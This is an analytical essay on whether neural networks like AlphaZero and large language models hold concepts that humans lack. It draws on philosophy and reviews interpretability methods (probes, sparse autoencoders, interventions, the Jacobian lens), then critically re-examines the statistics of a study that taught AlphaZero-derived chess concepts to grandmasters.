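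Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true. They do argue that interpretability research needs at least the weak version, but that need isn't evidence that the weak version is true. The weak version might also be too weak for some purposes. For example, someone could understand 99% of KataGo's play and still miss the way it misjudges a surrounded ring of stones.

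Philosophers have argued about the limits of human concepts for much longer, mostly without considering machines. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a language that can't be translated into ours at all. To recognise sounds as speech, we have to work out what the speakers believe and mean, and we can do that only by assuming that they agree with us about a great deal. If we could translate nothing, we would have no reason to call the sounds a language. He thought we could make sense of partial failures of translation, but only against a background of success. Kim's example of a hard word to translate, the Korean *jeong*, fits this view well. Hewitt and colleagues gloss it as an affection that develops only over time, sometimes mixed with hate, and admit that "affection" doesn't fully capture it. An English speaker can still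 learn much of its meaning from examples.

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that what exists may not depend on what we can recognise. He imagined people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They couldn't understand general relativity, and one of them could use Davidson's argument to conclude that there was nothing to understand. Neural networks weaken the argument further. Researchers can identify a function inside a network, remove it and measure how much worse the network performs, without translating the function. They could therefore have evidence that a machine concept exists and matters without knowing what it means.

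The physicist David Deutsch is more optimistic. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. He draws on the fact that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory. If a more intelligent being differs from us only in speed and memory, we can make up the difference with time and tools.

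But a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. The 13-layer policy network that AlphaGo used against Fan Hui needed about 1.4 billion multiplications to assess one position. Someone who did one multiplication a second without sleeping would finish in 44 years and have the right probability for every move, but perhaps no idea why any of them was good. Deutsch would agree that to understand a computation, a person also has to find the explanation. The universality of computers doesn't settle whether there is always an explanation short enough for a human to grasp.

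Colin McGinn thinks some explanations are permanently out of reach. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property. A rat may be closed to properties that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey to properties that humans can grasp. McGinn sees no reason why humans should be able to grasp every property, and he suspects that we can never understand how the brain produces consciousness.

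The comparison with animals shows that minds can have such limits, but it is weak evidence about ours. People have writing, mathematics and computers, which rats and monkeys lack, and use them to work with things they can't picture, such as spaces with a thousand dimensions. But people can calculate with such a space without understanding much about it, as the example of AlphaGo's network shows.

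A machine concept is alien if no human could learn it. If one person learns a concept, it isn't alien, but if everyone who tries fails, it still might not be, because they may have needed better teaching or more time. Even if researchers showed that a concept has no short description in terms people now use, people could acquire new terms. No machine concept is currently known to be alien, and nobody has shown that none could be.

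### Whether better systems think more like us

According to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, expected models' concepts to become easier or harder for humans to understand as models improve. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones have confused concepts because they aren't capable enough to represent the right ones. Concepts become clearer as models approach human ability, and increasingly alien beyond it. This was a guess about the general trend, not a measurement.

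*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. So a system well beyond human ability can still contain many concepts that people recognise. It may also contain less familiar concepts that such a search would miss, because the researchers mostly looked for concepts they already had.

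*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) predicts more convergence. It proposes that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. The proposed reasons are that the networks are all learning about the same world, and that the more tasks a network has to handle, the fewer representations work for all of them.

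Huh and colleagues compared pairs of networks using about a thousand captioned pictures. For a given picture or caption, they found the ten others that each network represented as most similar, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical lists and chance would give about 0.01. The overlap was therefore far above chance, but most of the nearest neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

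In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger networks can score as more similar simply because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

Hewitt and colleagues reject the idea that larger models will automatically come to share our concepts. They point out that people still can't explain why one meaningless word in a prompt sometimes drastically changes a model's answer. They also expect superhuman systems to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, because we don't yet know how to do what such systems can do. The first point is fair, but the second is less convincing because Goldberg's formulas outperformed the clinicians without using any concept the clinicians lacked.

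Even complete agreement between networks wouldn't show that people share their concepts. The standard attack on image classifiers fooled a second network about half the time, which suggests that the two networks had learned some of the same features, but people wouldn't have noticed the attack's changes to the photographs.

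## What probes and sparse autoencoders can confirm

To confirm that a direction in a network's activations represents a concept, researchers need to know, independently of that direction, when the concept is present. For example, chess players can go through a thousand positions and mark the ones that contain a passed pawn, which is a pawn with no enemy pawn in front of it on its own or a neighbouring file. If activations score high along the direction in those positions and low in the others, the direction represents passed pawns or something very similar. This is the usual test, and it can confirm that a network shares a human concept, but it can't confirm that a network has a concept no human has, because nobody can mark the positions where that concept is present.

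Labeling examples by the network's own activations doesn't help. If a direction has no obvious meaning, we could define its concept as "whatever makes activations score high along this direction". The direction would then match the concept perfectly, but a random direction would also match a concept defined this way, so the match is no evidence that the network has learned anything.

### Training a probe

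In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict human chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero's network. Each of the network's 20 main layers computes 16,384 numbers for a position. The team defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took some concepts from the evaluation code of the chess engine Stockfish 8, such as king safety, mobility and the overall score, and wrote another 116 for features such as forks, pins and pawn structures. People defined all of these concepts, and code then computed their values for each position.

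For each concept and layer, they fitted the formula

ĉ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where the h's are activations and ĉ is the predicted value of the concept. If c is the true value, training picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

average of (c − ĉ)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

over as many as 100,000 positions from human games. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe relies on only a few activations. Without a limit like this, a formula with 16,384 weights could fit accidents in the training positions.

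The team then scored the probe on 30,000 new positions with

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0. A probe that is right 90% of the time then scores 0.8.

They also trained probes directly on the board position, to see how much the network's calculations added, and on random numbers, to check that the method couldn't fit arbitrary data.

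The probes found many of the human concepts. Once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 of its million steps, the probe placed after ten layers predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75. The probe for whether the opponent was threatening checkmate got more accurate from layer to layer, which suggests that the network calculates at least one move ahead even without search. A second AlphaZero, trained from scratch, gave similar results. The probes could hardly predict some concepts, many of them to do with pawns.

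This is good evidence of shared concepts, but McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it. Testing on new positions doesn't help if the two also occur together there. Chess players could compose positions that have one without the other, but only because they know what the concept is.

### The part a probe doesn't explain

An r² of 0.75 means that the probe couldn't recover a quarter of the variation in the human label, Stockfish's score, from AlphaZero's activations. That quarter isn't evidence that AlphaZero knows things people don't, because probes for human concepts could score perfectly on a network with a hundred new concepts and poorly on a network with none.

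Low probe scores often have causes other than a new concept. Suppose part of the network marks a threatened queen with a separate activation for each square. A probe restricted to a few activations may use only those for the squares where queens are most often captured, and miss threats elsewhere. The network may also store the information in a form that no weighted sum of activations can recover. Or it may detect the same threats as Stockfish but give more weight to some of them.

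A probe's errors can still reveal something about the network. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 0.05% of test positions where their probe was furthest from Stockfish's score. In 12 of them the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation code can ignore a half-finished exchange of queens because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through the exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

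The errors therefore exposed a real difference between the two programs. But the researchers could see what the positions had in common because every chess player knows what it means to be able to take a queen. If the 12 positions had shared a property that nobody had a concept of, they would probably have looked like a random collection.

To find concepts that people lack, researchers need to look for what human concepts don't explain in the activations, using a method that doesn't start from labels. McGrath and colleagues tried one that broke each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns. One pattern in the third layer gave the number of opposing pieces that could move to each square. The team couldn't explain most of the patterns in later layers. Some may have been too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier layers, but the team may also have chosen the wrong number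 of patterns. Schut and colleagues later used convex optimisation to search AlphaZero for new concepts, also without labels.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Sparse autoencoders are now a common way to search a language model without labels. An autoencoder has a long list of features with directions d₁, d₂ and so on, often many more than there are numbers in the activation. For each activation h, it computes how strongly each feature is present, as a number sⱼ that is never negative, and then tries to rebuild the activation:

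ĥ = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + ….

Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the s's, to minimise

average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + …).

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, so most features are zero for any given input.

For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly by using the first direction at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, for a penalty of 7λ. It can also do so by using the third direction alone at strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the third direction alone because the penalty is lower.

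No term in this formula represents what a feature means or how the network uses it. As a result, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together in the data, the autoencoder can't reliably separate them without further assumptions.

The penalty can also produce odd categories. An autoencoder might have one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Because the penalty is larger when both are active, the general feature may switch off whenever the "lion" feature is on. Somebody who found only the general feature might think the language model uses the category "words starting with L, except lion", even though the exception comes from the autoencoder's penalty.

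### How features get labels

A person, or more often a language model, reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a short description of the feature. To test the description, researchers give it to a language model with a mixture of passages and have the model predict which ones activate the feature. The description scores higher the more often these predictions are right.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) scored labels this way on 100 passages where the feature was active and 100 where it wasn't. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62.

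The labeller has to use existing words, so it would give a feature for a new concept either a poor description or the name of something familiar that overlaps with it. A poor description would score badly, but a low score is weak evidence of novelty because many labels score badly for ordinary reasons, such as a careless description or a feature that mixes several things.

A high score doesn't rule out novelty either. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000 and its label is "legal text". Every passage where it is active is legal, but so are 2% of the others. On 100 active passages and 100 random inactive ones, the label is right 198 times out of 200, for a score of 0.99. But among 100,000 ordinary passages, about 2,100 are legal and the feature is active in only 100. The label doesn't distinguish those 100 from the other 2,000 legal passages, and whatever does may be the novel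 part of the concept.

### One neuron with three meanings

A label can also depend on which texts the labeller reads. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this for individual neurons, each of which supplies one number in an activation. The researchers ran several collections of sentences through the language model BERT and read the sentences that made a given neuron most active.

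For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of song titles. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. In the top sentences from novels, someone took an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Anyone who read only one of these collections would have had a clear but probably wrong idea of what the neuron represented.

To see how common such patterns were, two researchers read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or random sentences. The table shows how often both found a pattern.

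| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both readers found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear theme among the top examples isn't evidence that the network uses the direction for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the patterns partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest out in any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, and the same direction can show different themes in different collections.

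They recommend testing labels on several collections of text. This is a good way to reject a wrong label, but it doesn't supply the right one. If neuron 221 does respond to one property in all three collections, nobody has identified that property.

### Different features from the same network

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and Paulo and Belrose tested how much those weights affect the features it learns. They trained several autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They then paired the features of two runs as closely as possible. A pair counted as shared if its vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Both the vectors that detect the feature and those that rebuild the activation had to meet this threshold.

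The two runs on the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, shared only 30% of their features, compared with 42% on a much smaller model. Among nine autoencoders trained on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features still had good labels. One feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its closest match in the other run pointed in an almost unrelated direction and had a vague label that scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features the network really uses.

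The instability depends partly on the autoencoders' design. Most of these autoencoders kept a fixed number of features active instead of using the penalty in the formula above. Features overlapped more between autoencoders that used the penalty, and earlier studies of small autoencoders had found an overlap of over 90%.

A strange feature that appears in only one run may be a product of that run. Considering only features that appear in several runs would help exclude such products, but it could also exclude a new concept. Paulo and Belrose also found that features shared by more runs had better label scores on average, so this filter would tend to keep the familiar ones.

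### Random networks and missing activation

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied autoencoders to language models whose weights were random, so the models had learned nothing. The resulting features were about as easy to label automatically as those from trained models.

This is probably because a random network still passes on some of the structure of its input. For instance, the same word produces similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. A good label score may therefore show only that the feature follows something recognisable in the text. Before claiming that a trained network has learned a striking new category, researchers should check whether the same search finds equally striking ones in a random network.

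An autoencoder also fails to rebuild part of each activation, and that part could contain a new concept. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear formula could predict about half of the missing part from the original activation, and that larger autoencoders mostly struggled with the same passages as smaller ones.

Some of the missing part may well be features that the autoencoder hasn't learned yet, and some may be error that the autoencoder introduces. Unlike the remainder left by a probe, the missing part comes from the network's activations. But it has no features to label, so it is even harder to connect with a particular concept.

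### Unknown to whom?

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that sparse autoencoders' disappointing results mostly come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want to detect or control. To find out whether a text is in French, for example, you can label some examples and train a probe. An autoencoder is more useful when you don't know what to look for.

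*BehaviorBox* (2025), for example, uses an autoencoder to investigate where one language model does better than another, without guessing the answer in advance. The autoencoder receives a description of each word in its context and the probabilities the models assigned to that word. The method then looks for features on which the models differ.

This defence is convincing, but "unknown" here means unknown to the researcher at the start of the search, not unknown to everyone. The search ends with a description in ordinary words, such as a certain kind of punctuation after a certain kind of sentence. That description is a hypothesis that came from the autoencoder, and people can test it in the usual way, by labelling new examples and checking whether the pattern holds. If nobody can describe the feature, people can't test it this way.

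### A sign that something is missing

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect that a list of human concepts is incomplete. In its example, a traveller on a flat world navigates by his distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. On a round Earth, a traveller who dives into the ocean can get closer to both at once. The traveller has no concept of depth, but depth disturbs the relationship between two concepts he does have.

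Their method starts with a model that has to predict an outcome using only the known concepts, which gives each concept a direction, q₁ and q₂ for example. They then train a sparse autoencoder on the same activations and compare each of its directions d with the known ones. The comparison gives more weight to the parts of the activation that affect the prediction. A conflict occurs when

sign of sim(q₁, q₂) ≠ sign of sim(q₁, d) × sim(q₂, d),

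where sim measures how similar two directions are, from −1 to 1. If d is similar to both known concepts, for example, one would expect them to be similar to each other. When they are opposed instead, the product on the right is positive and the left side is negative.

The researchers tried this on 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment opposed each other, but both tended to occur with strong emotion. The measured conflict between the two sentiments was higher when the researchers left out emotional intensity. They got the same result with photographs of gulls and terns when they left out a wing pattern. Both differences were only just significant, with p-values of 0.049. An ordinary comparison that ignored the prediction task showed no difference in either case.

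In these tests, the researchers knew the missing concept because they had removed it. Emotional intensity is also an ordinary idea, so a conflict can arise just because a familiar concept is missing from the list.

Signs can conflict among familiar concepts without any contradiction or missing concept. Rain and lawn sprinklers are both positively correlated with wet grass, but they are negatively correlated with each other because people rarely run sprinklers in the rain. The method also picks the strongest conflict among all the autoencoder's features, and with thousands of features, some conflict might turn up by chance. The method could help researchers decide where to look for a new concept, but they would still have to work out what they had found.

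### Changing the activations

All the methods so far look for patterns in activations, and a pattern can exist without affecting the output. To find out whether a direction matters, researchers can change the activation and see what happens. They can add a multiple of the direction v,

h′ = h + αv,

or remove it, which for a v of length 1 means

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

If the output changes much more than it does for random directions of the same size, the network probably uses something along v.

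For a known concept, an intervention can also test what a direction means, because researchers can predict what should change. If v stands for French, adding it should make a model more likely to answer in French. Researchers can't make such a prediction for a direction that nobody understands. If removing one lowers a chess program's rating by 100 Elo points, the direction clearly matters, but it might stand for a new strategic idea or for which squares the kings are on.

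An intervention can also mislead people about how the network normally works. McGrath and colleagues warn that it may push activations into states that never occur in real use, which could make later layers produce nonsense. Makelov and colleagues described a subtler problem in 2023. Suppose that the first number in a layer tracks the concept but has no effect on the output, while the second would affect the output but is always 0 in normal use. An activation with the concept is (1, 0), and one without it is (0, 0). If researchers take the part of the first activation that lies along the diagonal and put it into the second, they get (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because the second number is no longer 0. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that the network uses the diagonal to represent the concept, even though the second number never varies in normal use.

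Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to the way that group trained and evaluated the method. The example above still shows that a change in output alone doesn't establish how a network represents something. Both groups also knew what the concept was in the cases they argued about, which wouldn't be true of a novel machine concept.

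### Directions that come with a word

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, get labels from the model's own vocabulary, so nobody has to guess a feature's meaning from examples. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word that the model can produce. They measure how a small change in an activation h at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same point in the text and later, and average over a thousand prompts:

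J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

Multiplying this by the matrix that turns the final layer into token scores gives one direction per token. Moving an activation along the direction for "orange" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "orange" now or later. To read an activation, the researchers list the tokens whose directions score highest.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" was prominent in the list. When they replaced the "soccer" part of the activations with an equal amount of "rugby", the model answered "Rugby", as expected if those words describe the activations correctly. The experiment therefore tests what that part of the activations means as well as whether it affects the answer.

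They then split the vectors for whole concepts into a part made up of a few token directions and a remainder. The token part typically accounted for only 6–7% of a vector's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

The token directions also matter for some kinds of reasoning. When the researchers removed the strongest ones from many layers, accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The removal hardly affected simple tasks, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative.

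This is strong evidence that the model uses concepts we have words for. But the method leaves out concepts without a word, since every direction it finds belongs to an existing token. Even the familiar concept of "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) appears as two separate tokens, though a reader who knows the phrase can put them together. A new concept might also appear as a handful of existing words, but nobody would know that they belonged together or how. The list doesn't show how its words are related, even familiar ones like "spider", "legs" and "eight".

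At any layer, the token directions account for at most 10% of the variation in activations. When Gurnee and colleagues compared their directions with sparse autoencoder features, the features outside the token part mostly concerned syntax and other routine bookkeeping, so the rest of the variation need not be alien to humans. This description relies on labels with the weaknesses described above. If Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle of explanatory optimism is right, people could eventually understand most or all of what matters in the remainder.

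At some points in a text, the highest-scoring tokens make no sense to the researchers. They suggest this could be noise from the averaging, a concept with no single-token name, or real content they are failing to recognise, but they don't know which.

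## The AlphaZero chess experiment

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts missing from human games, then tried to teach what they found to four world champions. Because people can't label positions that contain a concept nobody knows, the researchers used AlphaZero's own choices of move in place of human labels. Their preprint appeared in October 2023, and *PNAS* published a revised version in March 2025. The study covers each stage from the network's activations to the players' answers, but the evidence is stronger at some stages than at others.

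### Turning a choice of plan into a vector

Before each move, AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations, or lines. For each line, the search records an estimate of how good the resulting positions are and how often it explored them. Schut and colleagues compare the line AlphaZero chose with one it rejected. If AlphaZero chose a line because that line makes the pieces more active, for example, the network's representation of piece activity should be stronger throughout that line than in the rejected one.

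Let zₜ⁺ be a layer's activation after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ its activation at the same point in the rejected line. The method finds the vector v with the smallest L1 norm,

‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + …,

such that

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t.

Schut and colleagues require that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. They apply this requirement by keeping the L1 norm of v small, which pushes most of its entries to zero.

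As printed, these conditions have a loophole. The vector v = 0 satisfies all of them, and no vector is smaller. A working version needs some minimum margin, so suppose that the score has to be at least 1 higher in the preferred line. Here is an invented example with two steps and a layer of two numbers:

| Step | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
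| 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |

The vector has to satisfy 2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1 and 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives 4v₁ ≥ 2, so v₁ is at least 0.5, and the solution with the smallest L1 norm is v = (0.5, 0). The vector (1, 1) also meets both conditions, but its L1 norm is 2. The vector (0, 1) meets the condition at the first step but not the second. The method therefore selects the first number, which is higher in the preferred line at both steps.

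Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for those the researchers reverse the inequality. They skip pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because AlphaZero may have chosen between them arbitrarily. They also add rejected lines that branch off from the preferred one at later moves. Each added line puts more conditions on v, which makes it less likely that v fits noise or mixes several concepts.

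Even so, it is easy to find a vector that meets the conditions, whether or not there is a concept behind the plan. Comparing ten steps with five rejected lines would give only 50 conditions. Layer 19, one of the two layers Schut and colleagues concentrated on, has 16,384 numbers to adjust, so some vector will almost always satisfy them. They accept that many of their vectors represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position. When they tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled, it recovered them from few examples. That is a reason to trust the extraction, but it can't validate a vector that has no label.

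They also tried to start from promising positions. Using AlphaZero's games, they kept positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. The aim was to find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training. A footnote in the preprint by Schut and colleagues puts the stronger version's chances against the weaker one at 0.68, but the standard Elo formula gives

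1/(1 + 10^(−75/400)) ≈ 0.61.

A figure of 0.68 would need a gap of about 131 points. The error doesn't affect the search for vectors, but it makes the two versions look further apart than they were. A concept that AlphaZero learned late may also be one that people have long known, since AlphaZero didn't learn chess in the order that people do.

### Teaching another network

The first filter keeps only concepts that another network can learn. For each vector v, the researchers look for more positions, called prototypes, in which v scores higher at every step in the preferred line than in a rejected one. The teacher is the trained AlphaZero. For the student, they choose the latest version saved earlier in training whose top-ranked move matches the teacher's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so that the student can play chess but doesn't seem to have learned the concept.

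The student then trains on some of the prototypes. If π_t(m) and π_s(m) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to move m, training reduces

Σ π_t(m) log(π_t(m)/π_s(m)),

added up over the training positions. The sum is zero when the two networks give every move the same probability. Afterwards the researchers count how often the student picks the teacher's favourite move on prototypes it hasn't seen.

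After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that would have taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This comparison matters because any student would probably gain something from copying a stronger player.

But the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned was evidently not specific to the concept. The prototypes may have been better training material in general, perhaps because they came from positions where the right move depends on a long plan. The students also had the same design and early training as the teacher, so they may have learned its concepts more easily than a person would.

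This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the rule for choosing a student, presumably because, for most concepts, every version of AlphaZero had already learned the concept too well to serve as one. If so, most of the concepts were rejected without failing a teaching test, probably because AlphaZero had learned them early in training.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

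To decide which layers to search, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They then computed the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe it.

| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
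| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

Layer 19 is the last of the main layers, and layer 23 belongs to the part of the network that proposes moves. Schut and colleagues treat rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, so they take the 412 extra directions in layer 19 as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't.

A simpler explanation is that AlphaZero's games contain a wider variety of positions. The researchers reply that this should also have raised the rank of the input, which is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games. But new combinations of familiar features don't always raise the rank of the input. Suppose a position is described by two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the network adds a third that is 1 only when both of the others are 1. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have rank 2, and including (1, 1) leaves the rank at 2. Inside the network, the three positions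 become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which have rank 3. An unusual arrangement of ordinary pieces could raise the rank in layer 19 in the same way.

The result also depends on the sample of games. Adding positions can raise a set's rank but cannot lower it, and neither set's rank was close to the maximum, so more grandmaster games might have supplied some of the missing directions.

The second filter works on one vector at a time. It compares how well the k main directions from each set of games can rebuild the concept vector:

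novelty = (error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions),

where the error is the squared distance between v and the closest vector that the k directions can make. For example, let v = (0, 1) and k = 1. If the human direction is (1, 0), it can't rebuild any of v, and the error is 1. If AlphaZero's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the closest it gets is 0.8 times itself, which leaves an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The novelty score is 0.64. Using the same k for both sets stops AlphaZero's games from winning just because they have more directions. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions did better for every k they tried.

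The second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first, the teaching test. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teaching test and about 17 would pass both filters.

The novelty filter seems to me the weakest part of the method. The vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games had a built-in advantage in the comparison. If vectors for familiar ideas such as king safety would also pass when extracted from AlphaZero's games, then passing is weak evidence of novelty. Both sets of directions also come from AlphaZero's network. The "human" set describes how AlphaZero represents positions that grandmasters reached, which is different from what grandmasters know. A player who understands a queen sacrifice but thinks it too risky won't play it, so it won't appear in her games. The filter can therefore show that a concept is less typical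 of a sample of human games, which is a much weaker claim than that no human knows it.

### Four champions and 103 answers

The participants were all current or former world champions of some kind. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same ones.

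In the first phase, the players tried four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described any concept to them. Schut and colleagues say that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this counts the first set twice, so only about 24 to 32 were different. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

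| Grandmaster | Before | After | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 to 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33 to 58 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25 to 42 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38 to 44 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | |

The counts come from the published version. The last player's results are slightly inconsistent, since 7 of 15 is 47%, while the preprint's 44% and the published gain of 6 points both fit 7 of 16.

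Altogether, the players' share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. If the correct answers had fallen at random across the two phases, the probability of a gap at least this unlikely would be 0.024 by Fisher's exact test, or 0.040 if the last player answered 16 puzzles. Both are significant at the usual 5% level, but a rough 95% interval for the gain runs from 4 to 40 percentage points. Much of the gain also comes from the first player. Without that player, the total goes from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and the probability rises to about 0.17.

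Fisher's test treats the 103 answers as independent, which they weren't. A player who grasps one concept may solve several of its puzzles, and a player who is tired may miss several in a row. Counting concepts instead of answers allows for some of this dependence. Scores went up on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and went down on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time. Counting players provides even less evidence, since all four would improve one time in 16 if each were equally likely to improve or get worse.

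Schut and colleagues report a much firmer result, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. The average is right, because 11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts is 0.85, but the standard error is too low. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The smallest standard error consistent with those counts and a total gain of 11 is 0.32, which occurs if five concepts gained two puzzles, three gained one and two lost one. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The published figure might be a squared standard error, since 0.32² is about 0.10, but that is a guess.

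The players probably did better on the second set of puzzles by more than luck would explain, but the improvement was too small for us to be sure. None of these tests shows what caused it.

### Why the scores might have risen

The experiment had no control group. A grandmaster who has just studied a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions knows that the answer is often a quiet, odd-looking move, and can look for one in the next set of puzzles without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players at this level look for non-obvious ideas all the time, so a hint to do so should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. That is reasonable, but these players solved only a quarter of the puzzles at first, so a hint could still have helped them a lot.

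When the researchers taught networks, they dealt with the same problem by training other student networks on random positions. A similar check for people would be to show some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then test everyone on the same concepts. If these grandmasters improved as much as those who had studied the concepts, the concepts wouldn't explain the gain.

Players also solved different puzzles in the first and third phases. The researchers assigned the puzzles to phases at random, but with only four per concept in each phase, one set could easily have been harder by chance. Each player had different concepts, so no puzzle appeared in the first phase for one player and in the third for another. Swapping the two sets for half of the players would have separated learning from difficulty, but it would have required at least two players per concept. The researchers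 preferred to cover more concepts because they couldn't tell in advance which ones people would be able to learn.

Another limitation is that the study marked answers against AlphaZero's choices. This standard is sensible because AlphaZero plays much better than any of the four grandmasters, but someone can get better at predicting its moves without understanding the reasons for them. Schut and colleagues accordingly describe their main finding as an improvement in finding moves "aligned with AZ's choices".

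### A concept that one player seemed to learn

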